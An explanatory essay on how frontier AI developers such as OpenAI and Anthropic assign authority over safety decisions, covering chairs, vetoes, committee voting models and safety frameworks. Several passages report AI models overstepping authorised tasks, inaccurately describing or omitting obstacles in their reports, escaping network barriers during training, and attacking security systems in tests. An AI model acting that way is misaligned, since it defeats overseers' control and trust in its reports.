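# Who chairs the safety bodies of a frontier AI developer, and who decides when safety and commercial goals conflict

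## Boards, councils and the decisions they take

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They regularly have to decide whether a model is safe enough to build, use or sell, and the safer answer often costs money. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, and observers expected it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

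GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly in internal tests. It tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Jain also described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", which means not giving up on a task when something gets in the way. The model was better than earlier models at avoiding laziness.

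Safety and commercial goals can conflict over how persistent a model should be. For example, a user might ask a model to repair a program when the model lacks permission to open a file it needs. A model that stops there leaves the work unfinished, while a more persistent one looks for another way in, which may be one the user never agreed to. Customers pay for finished work, so some of the persistence that creates this safety problem also has commercial value. Tests can measure how often a model oversteps, but someone has to decide how often is too often.

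Neither Jain nor the reporters named the person or body that made the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a commentary in the AI newsletter Transformer, called it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI acted without a government, but didn't identify anyone inside the company. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company pacing its releases, but it uses "we" throughout and doesn't name who decided. It adds that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of its nonprofit's board, which leaves open whether either body considered this model. OpenAI's written rules give the release decision to the chief executive or a delegate, so Sam Altman or someone he picked most likely made it, though none of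 these accounts confirms this.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision had a downside for OpenAI. It came a day before the company's annual conference for software developers, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. It was therefore a safety trade-off, a decision that gives up time, revenue or capability for more safety, or the reverse. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The decision is some evidence against that allegation, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it without knowing who made it and how close they came to deciding otherwise.

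### The levels of an AI company

A bad test result can pass up through six levels of an AI company, starting with the safety team, the researchers and engineers who test models and build safeguards around them. They usually have less say over the launch date than anyone above them, although they know more about the model.

The next level is the safety council, a body of executives and staff that reviews models and either advises on safeguards or decides on them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards to the chief executive. Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

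The members of a company's board, called directors, are legally responsible for the company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Most directors work part-time, meet a few times a year and depend on the managers for their information. Boards therefore hand some subjects to committees, which are small groups of directors with time to go into detail. Nearly every large company has a committee to oversee its accounts, and a safety committee oversees safety in the same way. It often consists of independent directors, who are not employees or managers and have no tie that might compromise their judgement. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and has the power to halt a release.

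OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode is weak evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous model. It does show that the power to dismiss a chief executive may be worth little when staff and investors oppose the dismissal.

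Shareholders are at the top of a company's structure. They normally elect the directors and otherwise stay out of management, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement. The OpenAI Foundation holds only 26 per cent of the commercial company but appoints and removes all of its directors. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

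A chart of these boards and councils may still not show who decides about a particular model. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus, which described the company to investors, does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

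### What a chair does

Every board, committee and council has a chair, the person who leads it. The word covers quite different jobs.

The chair of a board calls its meetings, settles the agenda, makes sure the directors get their papers in good time, runs the discussion and puts questions to a vote. A board chair ordinarily has one vote, plus a casting vote to break ties in some companies, and can't overrule the majority or remove a director who disagrees. Most of the chair's influence comes from deciding what the board discusses and when. For example, if the chair schedules a worrying test result for the week after a launch instead of a month before it, the directors lose the chance to decide whether the launch should go ahead.

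A council of managers works differently because its members are employees. They owe their jobs directly or indirectly to the chief executive, and some may report to the council's chair. The council may vote, but the vote is often not binding, and the chair either makes the decision or passes a recommendation to someone more senior, who is free to ignore it. The chair's power depends on their rank in the company. If the chief executive chairs the council, the other members only advise, but if a head of safety does, the whole council may be advisory, including the chair. The chief executive can usually also change the council's membership or dissolve it.

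A manager who chairs a safety body sees the test results early and can question the people who ran the tests, but has a boss and probably owns shares whose value depends on the next launch. An independent director is freer to say no, but may be the last to hear about a problem, through a summary that the managers wrote.

### The public benefit corporation and the discretion of directors

Company law mostly does not settle what directors must do when safety and profit conflict.

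The usual norm in the United States is that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. It is strongest in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) took this norm to mean that directors should put profit first when it conflicts with safety, but they noted that directors have wide discretion in practice. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. A board that withholds a model can argue that a scandal would cost shareholders more than a late launch, and a judge will very rarely try to work out whether that is true. The rule equally protects a board that reads the same test results and releases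 the model. Because the law leaves directors so much discretion, other pressures on managers matter more, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought that most of those favour profit.

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. This form makes caution easier to defend, since directors who give up revenue for safety no longer have to present the choice as profitable in the long run. It does much less to make directors cautious, because they decide how much weight each interest gets and could consider safety in every decision but favor revenue each time. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly criticized benefit corporations in general for relying on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure,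 none of which does much to stop a company from using the public benefit as a pretext.

In October 2024, when OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop its nonprofit form, they warned that benefit-corporation status would then be a "fig leaf". OpenAI converted its business a year later, but the nonprofit kept the right to choose the directors, which meets part of their objection. They thought the wording of directors' duties matters less than who makes the decisions and who picks those people. The same reasoning applies inside the company, where the outcome depends on who gets to choose when the law allows both the cautious option and the risky one.

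### Four kinds of safety trade-off

Releasing a model is the decision outsiders notice, but it comes late. Three other kinds of decision also matter, and they don't all suit the same decision-maker.

**Whether to train.** In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of learning from huge amounts of data, from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted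 the delay. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If the improvements look insufficient in January, the company intends to wait longer. The published explanation again identifies the decision-maker only as "we".

A decision about training can also come up during a run, with no time to convene anybody. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around the company's network barriers and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and has since built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Somebody on duty needs the authority to give that order, and a more senior person or body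 can decide later when to resume.

**Whether to use a model inside the company.** A company may use an unreleased model to write its code and help build the model's successor. Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). The wait applies to models that push the frontier of performance. If Anthropic has confirmed that a model is safe to use internally, staff may use it for security and safety research during the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company gives up two weeks of faster research so that its scientists can study the model. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Outsiders are least likely to hear about decisions like these on internal use. According to Israel National News'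 *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but he used the phrase "extremely high bar" only for models that it ships to users.

**Whether to release.** OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of two faults, one of which was poor reporting to the user. It said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that a decision not to release is often only a delay. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 and not GPT-6.1, it doesn't show how far the reporting fault had shrunk,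 only that someone at OpenAI judged what remained of it to be acceptable.

Requests for exceptions to a safety framework rarely become public, so the following example is invented. A framework requires outside testers to finish attacking a model's safeguards before launch. The testers need ten more days, but a rival has announced a launch for Friday, and a product manager asks to ship now and finish the tests afterwards. The company has already set the rule, so the only remaining question is who may waive it. Each waiver may look reasonable on its own, but after enough of them the framework no longer describes what the company does. A company can also be stricter than its framework requires. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may halt a model that meets all of the company's thresholds.

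Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right call on GPT-6.1 Astra, but he called it "idiotic" to rely on developers to keep making such calls, because they profit from having the best model on the market and their competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also asks for legislation, with mandatory testing and audits. Even then, a developer would have to assess the risks itself before training a frontier model or using one internally, and somebody there would have to judge whether the result was good enough to go ahead. So it still matters who should chair each developer's safety body and what the chair should be able to decide.

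## Advice, approval, veto and final decision

A safety body that concludes a model is too dangerous to release may or may not be able to stop the launch, depending on the kind of authority it has. Companies use terms for this authority, such as "approval" and "veto", loosely.

A body that only gives advice, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can't delay a launch. Its advice still has some influence, because a chief executive who launches despite a written warning can't later claim that nobody saw the problem.

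An approval right means that an action may not go ahead until a named body agrees. A stop right lets a body halt an action that would otherwise go ahead. People call both a veto, and the result is the same when the body openly says no. If the body says nothing, the action goes ahead under a stop right but not under an approval right.

A committee with a veto can refuse a release but can't order one. An override is the power to reverse someone else's decision, so it can turn a refusal into an approval. If the chief executive may release a model after the safety committee has refused it, the committee's role is advisory in practice, even if the rules give it a right of approval.

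German law gives the chairs of some large companies' supervisory boards a casting vote to break ties. On a committee of five, such a vote can matter only if someone is absent or abstains.

In a sole decision, one person settles the matter without needing anyone else's agreement. This differs from final decision authority, which is the power to settle a question so that nobody else in the company can reverse it. OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone that a model is safe enough to release, but that decision isn't final because the Safety and Security Committee can halt the release. His decision not to release a model may well be final unless the board replaces him, because the power to halt releases doesn't include the power to order one.

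### When the body is silent, split or in the dark

If management wants to launch a model and a safety committee of four directors splits two to two, the outcome depends on whether the committee has a right to approve launches or a right to stop them. With an approval right, the model waits because there is no majority for launching it, whereas with a stop right, it is released because there is no majority for stopping it. A chair with a casting vote would break the tie in either case.

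Silence has the same effect as a tie. If the directors are travelling or waiting for the results of another test, an approval right prevents the company from releasing the model until they answer, while a stop right allows the release to go ahead. A charter can treat a proposal as approved unless the committee objects within, say, five days. Even if the company calls this an approval right, it is a stop right with a deadline.

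A committee that can only veto a launch may also never hear about it. Managers who keep quiet may break no rule unless the company requires them to notify the committee. If the launch needs the committee's approval, managers who go ahead without it have broken a rule, and anyone who checks can see that the signature is missing. But someone still has to decide which actions need approval, and if management decides, it also controls when the committee is asked. An update to an existing model might not count as a release, and neither might a trial with a few hundred customers or use by the company's own staff.

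Giving every safety body an approval right, so that silence always means no, would sometimes block the safer option. If a model already on sale develops a fault and the repair needs approval, the faulty version keeps running while the committee is silent. Approval is also little use against something that starts to go wrong after the committee has agreed to it, like the training run that got around OpenAI's network barriers in September 2026. Somebody needs a stop right for such cases.

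*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economic theory of who controls decisions, describes an arrangement called contingent delegation, in which a subordinate can start a project without asking and the superior can shut it down afterwards at a cost. A sensible superior then intervenes only if letting the project run would lose more than reversing it would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing a launched model would cost a company $30 million in refunds and lost customers. The company would withdraw the model over a fault that threatened $100 million of harm, but not over one that threatened $10 million. If the directors had reviewed the model before launch, when holding it back cost very little, they would have refused it in both cases.

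### Writing a rule, applying it and waiving it

A company can let one body write a safety rule, another apply it and a third waive it. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards for any model that helps untrained people succeed at a dangerous task in more than 20 per cent of trials. A new model then scores 21 per cent, and the safeguards would take two months to build.

If a model scores 21 on a safety test with a limit of 20, the developer still has at least three ways to launch on time. Whoever applies the rule can point out that the test has a margin of error of three points, so 21 doesn't clearly exceed 20. Whoever can grant exceptions can accept that the model is over the limit and allow this one launch anyway. Whoever writes the framework can raise the limit to 25.

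Waiving a safety rule, rewriting the framework and interpreting a test result generously can all lead to the same model being released, but they leave very different records. A waiver records that the company knowingly departed from its own rule. A rewrite leaves two versions of the framework, which outsiders can compare if the company published both. A generous interpretation may leave only a pass recorded in a report. A committee that must approve every waiver therefore has less power than it seems to if managers interpret the results, because they can avoid needing a waiver.

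### Formal and real authority

A body can hold the right to decide and still not control the decision. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. They argue that the gap between the two depends mostly on who has the information.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate, and one of their own examples is a board of directors and its management. The two sides can choose among several projects that look alike at first. Each side has a favourite, but has to investigate to find out which project it is. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability E, which rises with the effort it puts in, and management learns it with probability e. If the board finds out, it picks its own favourite. If only management finds out, management recommends *its* favourite and the board accepts, because choosing blindly would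 be worse and refusing would yield nothing. The board's expected payoff is then:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of the board's own investigation

B is what the board gains from its favourite project. α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of B that the board can expect from management's favourite project, so it measures how closely the board's and management's interests align.

Suppose the board learns enough to decide in 20 per cent of cases and management, independently, in 90 per cent. The board then makes 20 per cent of the decisions and management makes 72 per cent. In the other 8 per cent, neither knows enough to start anything. The board has formal authority throughout, but when it knows too little to decide for itself, approving management's proposal is its best choice rather than a sign of laziness or weakness.

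Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that management's preferred project never leaves the board worse off than doing nothing, so the board can approve it without checking. This assumption fits safety badly, because a dangerous AI model might leave the board worse off. Aghion and Tirole deal with this case in a footnote. If one of the projects would cause a loss, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that project out. This only works with what they call hard information, meaning information that the other side can easily verify. A complete set of test logs that an outside expert can rerun comes close to this standard, unlike a manager's assurance that the team feels comfortable. An approval right is therefore worth more than the number of refusals suggests, provided that the committee uses it to demand evidence it can check.

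Formal authority can also discourage subordinates from sharing information. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding what he knows, because a well-informed superior will overrule him. When their interests are close, the superior's authority can instead encourage him to share. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch has some reason to withhold information from a committee that can veto it, and less reason if the committee only advises.

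The more often a superior overrules a subordinate, the less the subordinate gains from finding things out, and the less effort he puts into it. This is an argument for letting safety researchers make some decisions themselves, since people whose warnings are overruled every time may stop searching for faults. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checking improves behaviour. Safety work includes both, since skipping a required test is plainly wrong, but thinking of a test that isn't on the list takes initiative.

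Aghion and Tirole offer only scattered evidence for their theory and concede that real authority is hard to measure. One method they suggest is to count how often superiors overrule subordinates, correcting for self-censorship, since people don't propose what they expect to be rejected. A safety committee that has never refused a launch might be a rubber stamp, or it might be so strict that managers drop doubtful launches before it sees them. An outsider would need to know about the dropped proposals to tell which.

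### What a chair can do without a vote

A chair who controls the agenda can decide an issue alone by never scheduling a vote. This blocks a launch if it needs the committee's approval, but lets the launch proceed if the committee only has the right to stop it.

Because checking takes time, a superior in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates urgent decisions less and is more likely to rubber-stamp them. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only once the annual report reaches them and usually have to accept it. They also suggest, though they don't model it formally, that a subordinate might deliberately delay presenting a project the superior would dislike. A superior who understood this would examine late proposals more closely. A safety chair could respond with a rule that postpones a launch if the test results arrive less than ten days before it.

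The chair also has a large say in what information the committee requests. The committee could ask for a two-page summary from the head of product, or for the raw results and a memo from whoever on the safety team disagreed. It could also ask to meet the researchers for an hour without their managers. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argued that an organisation's mistakes depend on who gathers which information and who passes it to whom, both of which a chair can change without a vote.

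Finally, a chair can speak publicly. Journalists, regulators and staff will listen if the chair of a safety committee says the company ignored the committee's advice, and they will certainly notice a resignation. This makes it riskier for the company to override the chair. But a chair who resigns in protest has no further influence inside the company, and one who complains in public every month may soon find that managers share as little as possible.

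The chair of a central bank's rate-setting committee can have more influence than a single vote implies. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) describes Alan Greenspan as coming close to dictating the decisions of the committee that sets American interest rates. It also cites an estimate by Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea that an earlier chairman, Arthur Burns, carried about as much weight as all the other members together. At the Bank of England, by contrast, Governor Mervyn King let his committee outvote him, partly to show that it could. All these chairs led committees that vote on interest rates, so most of the difference in their influence must come from custom and personality. A safety committee's charter will probably also be a poor guide to its chair's influence.

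### Five judges: an illustration

An example with invented numbers can show how different voting rules affect mistakes. Five judges examine a model independently. Each has a 0.8 probability of catching a dangerous model and a 0.2 probability of wrongly objecting to a safe one. A chief executive, if included, is a sixth judge with the same abilities.

| Who decides | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models missed if the briefing omits the fault in 10% of dangerous cases |
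|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.03% | 67% | 10.03% |
| Chief executive and committee majority must both agree to release | 1.2% | 25% | 11.0% |

A majority vote misses a dangerous model only if at least three of the five judges miss it, which happens 5.8 per cent of the time. If any single judge can veto, all five have to miss it, and the probability of that is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. However, all five must then also approve every safe model, which happens only a third of the time. If both the chief executive and the committee must approve, they miss a dangerous model 1.2 per cent of the time (0.2 × 5.8 per cent) but block a quarter of the safe models.

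In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how many approvals a committee should require. The number depends on the members' error rates and on the quality of the projects they review, measured as the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones. If that ratio is 1 and members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, a simple majority is best.

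Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that the error rates are those in the illustration. Under their formula, a majority of five is the best rule if releasing a dangerous model does between roughly 2 and 36 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. From 36 to 576 times, four of the five should have to approve. Giving every member a veto is best only when the ratio is above 576. The ratio would be far lower than that for a model that is rude to customers, but it might be far higher for one that could help somebody start a pandemic.

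Sah and Stiglitz also point out that asking judges one after another can take fewer evaluations than asking them all at once, with the same errors, because later judges never look at what earlier ones rejected. A committee that reviews only the launches a chief executive already wants works like this. It saves the directors time, but they never see the models the chief executive turned down, so they can't learn what standard he applies.

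The last column of the table assumes that management's summary leaves out the fault in 10 per cent of dangerous cases. No judge objects in those cases because the papers contain nothing to object to, so every rule misses at least 10 per cent of dangerous models. A sole decider now misses less than three times as many dangerous models as the individual veto does, down from more than 600 times as many.

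This floor assumes that the judges don't object when the papers show no fault. If each judge objected to 20 per cent of such models, as they do with safe ones, the individual veto would miss only 3.3 per cent. But it would catch the hidden faults by chance, through the same mistaken objections that block two thirds of the safe models. A company that wanted fewer misses would do better to improve the briefing.

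The arithmetic also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, but in practice they wouldn't be. Members of a safety body read the same test report, often have similar training, and may own shares in the same company. If all five always made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one judge. If they shared a single opinion half the time and judged separately the other half, the majority would miss about 13 per cent of dangerous models, and the individual veto would miss 10 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Adding more members would help very little. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, similarly argued that no number of people can guarantee a perfect decision in an organisation, because they pass on information imperfectly and contaminate each other's judgement.

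Equal ability is another simplifying assumption. A company can't tell in advance whether its chief executive will catch 95 per cent of dangerous models or 65 per cent. Sah argued that when people differ in ability and nobody can fully see the difference beforehand, concentrating authority makes results more volatile, even if the average stays the same. He was writing about governments, but a company with a sole decider takes the same risk.

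### Experiments with groups and leaders

The economist Alan Blinder came to think committees were slow while he was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this on students, mostly from Princeton, who played two games alone and in groups of five, with 20 sessions of each game.

In one game the students drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At a random moment within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour and 30 per cent of the other, and the students had to say which colour now dominated. They earned 60 points for a right answer and lost one for each draw between the change and their answer. Groups got the colour right 89.3 per cent of the time and individuals 84.3 per cent. Groups waited for 6.6 draws on average and individuals for 6.4, a difference that could be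 due to chance.

The other game put the students in charge of a central bank. They set the interest rate in a simulated economy for 20 quarters and tried to keep unemployment near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent. Early on, a lasting shock hit the economy, partly hidden by random noise, and they had to notice it and respond. They lost one point from their score for each tenth of a percentage point off target and ten for each change in the rate. Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 and individuals 85.3. The first move went the wrong way in 9.5 per cent of group games and 15.7 per cent of individual ones. As in the urn game, groups were no slower, measured by the quarters of data they waited for. Blinder and Morgan didn't time anyone, but they were quite sure that groups took longer by the clock in the urn game.

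In *Committees versus individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) ran a similar interest-rate game at the London School of Economics and also found that groups of five did better than individuals. They attributed some of the improvement to majority voting, and a further significant part to members sharing information and watching how the others voted.

These gains are real but much smaller than independent judges would achieve. Individuals in the urn game were wrong 15.7 per cent of the time. If five of them had each drawn their own balls and then voted without talking, a majority would have been wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. The actual groups were wrong 10.7 per cent of the time. Each group watched a single series of draws together, as a committee reads a single briefing, so an unlucky series misled every member.

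The experiments also give a reason to doubt the value of individual vetoes. Half of the group rounds required a majority and half required all five students to agree, but the rule made almost no difference. In the urn game, groups were right 89.2 per cent of the time under majority rule and 89.5 per cent under unanimity. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always joined them immediately. The students had a few dollars at stake and most didn't know each other, so it seems unlikely that an executive whose boss is in the room would find it easier to dissent.

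Blinder and Morgan's later experiment, *Leadership in Groups*, tested whether having a leader improves a group's decisions. It used the same interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley, in groups of four or eight. Everyone played twelve rounds alone, twelve in a group and twelve more alone. In about half of the groups, the student with the best solo score became the leader, who reported the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. Groups again beat individuals, by 86.6 to 81.1, but groups with a leader did no better than groups without one. After an adjustment for members' skill, groups without a leader scored 0.16 points higher, with a standard error of 0.74, so the difference was effectively zero.

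This wasn't because the leaders were poor players. They had outscored the rest of their group by almost 11 points when playing alone, and they still did better when everyone went back to solo play. Yet the members' average skill predicted a group's score much better than the leader's skill did. The casting vote had little effect because ties were rare.

Blinder and Morgan warned against reading too much into this. Their leaders worked with strangers for ninety minutes, and some may have been passive. Students may also have taken charge in the groups that had no official leader. Blinder and Morgan thought a leader might matter more in a crisis or in a group that disagreed about its goals.

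A safety committee faces something like the students' problem. The evidence arrives gradually and is noisy, and the members have to choose between acting now and waiting for more. This similarity is reason to take the advantage of groups over individuals seriously, at least for a planned release, where the company can wait for a meeting. The students' results are weak evidence about emergencies, where elapsed time matters.

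The leadership result carries over less well to safety committees. The students all had the same goal because the scoring rule set how much a point of inflation counted against a point of unemployment. No such rule sets how many weeks of revenue a given reduction in risk is worth, and members of a safety committee may disagree about that. The students also saw all the available data, so their leader never had to consider what management had left out or insist on seeing the full test results. A chair who did that well could improve a committee's decisions in a way the experiment could not detect.

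## The chief executive as final decision-maker

In most businesses, managers decide whether to launch a product, and the board hears about it afterwards, if at all. AI companies have largely kept this arrangement for dangerous models. OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release. At least until early 2026, Anthropic's safety policy gave that decision to its chief executive and one other officer. At Meta and xAI, a founder who controls the company can make the decision himself.

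### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing risk of severe harm significantly worse, and a Critical model creates a new kind of risk. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

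The process starts with automated tests. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones.

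The recommendation goes to the chief executive or his delegate, who accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse it or order a different course. The wording of the board's power is broad enough that it could also overturn a refusal to release, but it seems very unlikely that a board would order its managers to sell a model they think is dangerous.

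The chief executive also has a lot of influence over the advice he gets. He or his delegate appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. He can also decide without the group taking part. Under OpenAI's rules, the group can't "filibuster", meaning it can't hold up a decision by failing to finish its own work. The rule makes sense in an emergency, but it isn't limited to emergencies.

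The group also recommends changes to the Framework, and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them. He therefore makes management's final decisions on both writing and applying the rules. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

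Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. This gives them a small check on the chief executive, because they may find out if he overrides the recommendation.

### A second framework and an unfinished revision

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It didn't replace the older Preparedness Framework. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called that document "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

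| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting legal requirements |
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, among other severe harms |
| Models it covers | Models for release, and some that only staff use | Mainly models on release, and in some cases internal ones that might evade oversight |
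| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses each model and recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Its recommendations inform a written justification for accepting the risk |

Under the newer framework, OpenAI has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail, which gives a reviewer something to check. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called the newer framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, noting, for example, that it lacks the requirement to stop developing a model at the Critical level. OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework, so the stricter promises are in the Preparedness Framework, which has less legal force.

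OpenAI had to apply the stricter promises to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. If a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack capability, the Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the Framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra close to the threshold, OpenAI was still only planning the rewrite (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

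Two weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The Framework was still the April 2025 version.

Not For Private Gain accused OpenAI of improvising its safeguards when it already needed them. OpenAI could reply that it did specify them, though only in a blog post, and point to its test results. In a simulated cyber evaluation without production safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. It is arguable whether this satisfies the Framework. Under OpenAI's own rules, the chief executive or his delegate had the authority to decide, and the company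 had a valuable model almost ready to sell.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Framework by December 2026. The existing Framework refers to a single board, but OpenAI now has two, one for the nonprofit and one for the business, so the Framework doesn't specify which board may reverse the chief executive's decision.

The chain also depends on the people who write the reports. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) says the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Disbanding such a team would not change the written procedure, but it could affect how much the chief executive hears about a model's dangers.

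### Anthropic's chain of decision and the November pause

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version it adopted in May 2025, staff sent their report on a model's capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decided whether the model had crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards were sufficient and whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need approval from either body.

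A second decision-maker helps only if he is willing to say no to the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders. He therefore has more standing to disagree with the chief executive than most employees do, but he also has a large stake in the company's growth.

Anthropic's chief executive could apply the policy with one colleague but needed the board's approval to change it. OpenAI's chief executive can both apply and change its policy unless the board steps in.

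Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member defended the new, more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Flexibility gives more power to whoever applies the policy. When the main question is no longer whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, somebody has to judge how much caution the situation calls for while the company is trying to beat its competitors.

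On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model's pretraining. It also announced a separate pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which quoted Amodei as writing of "costly delays".

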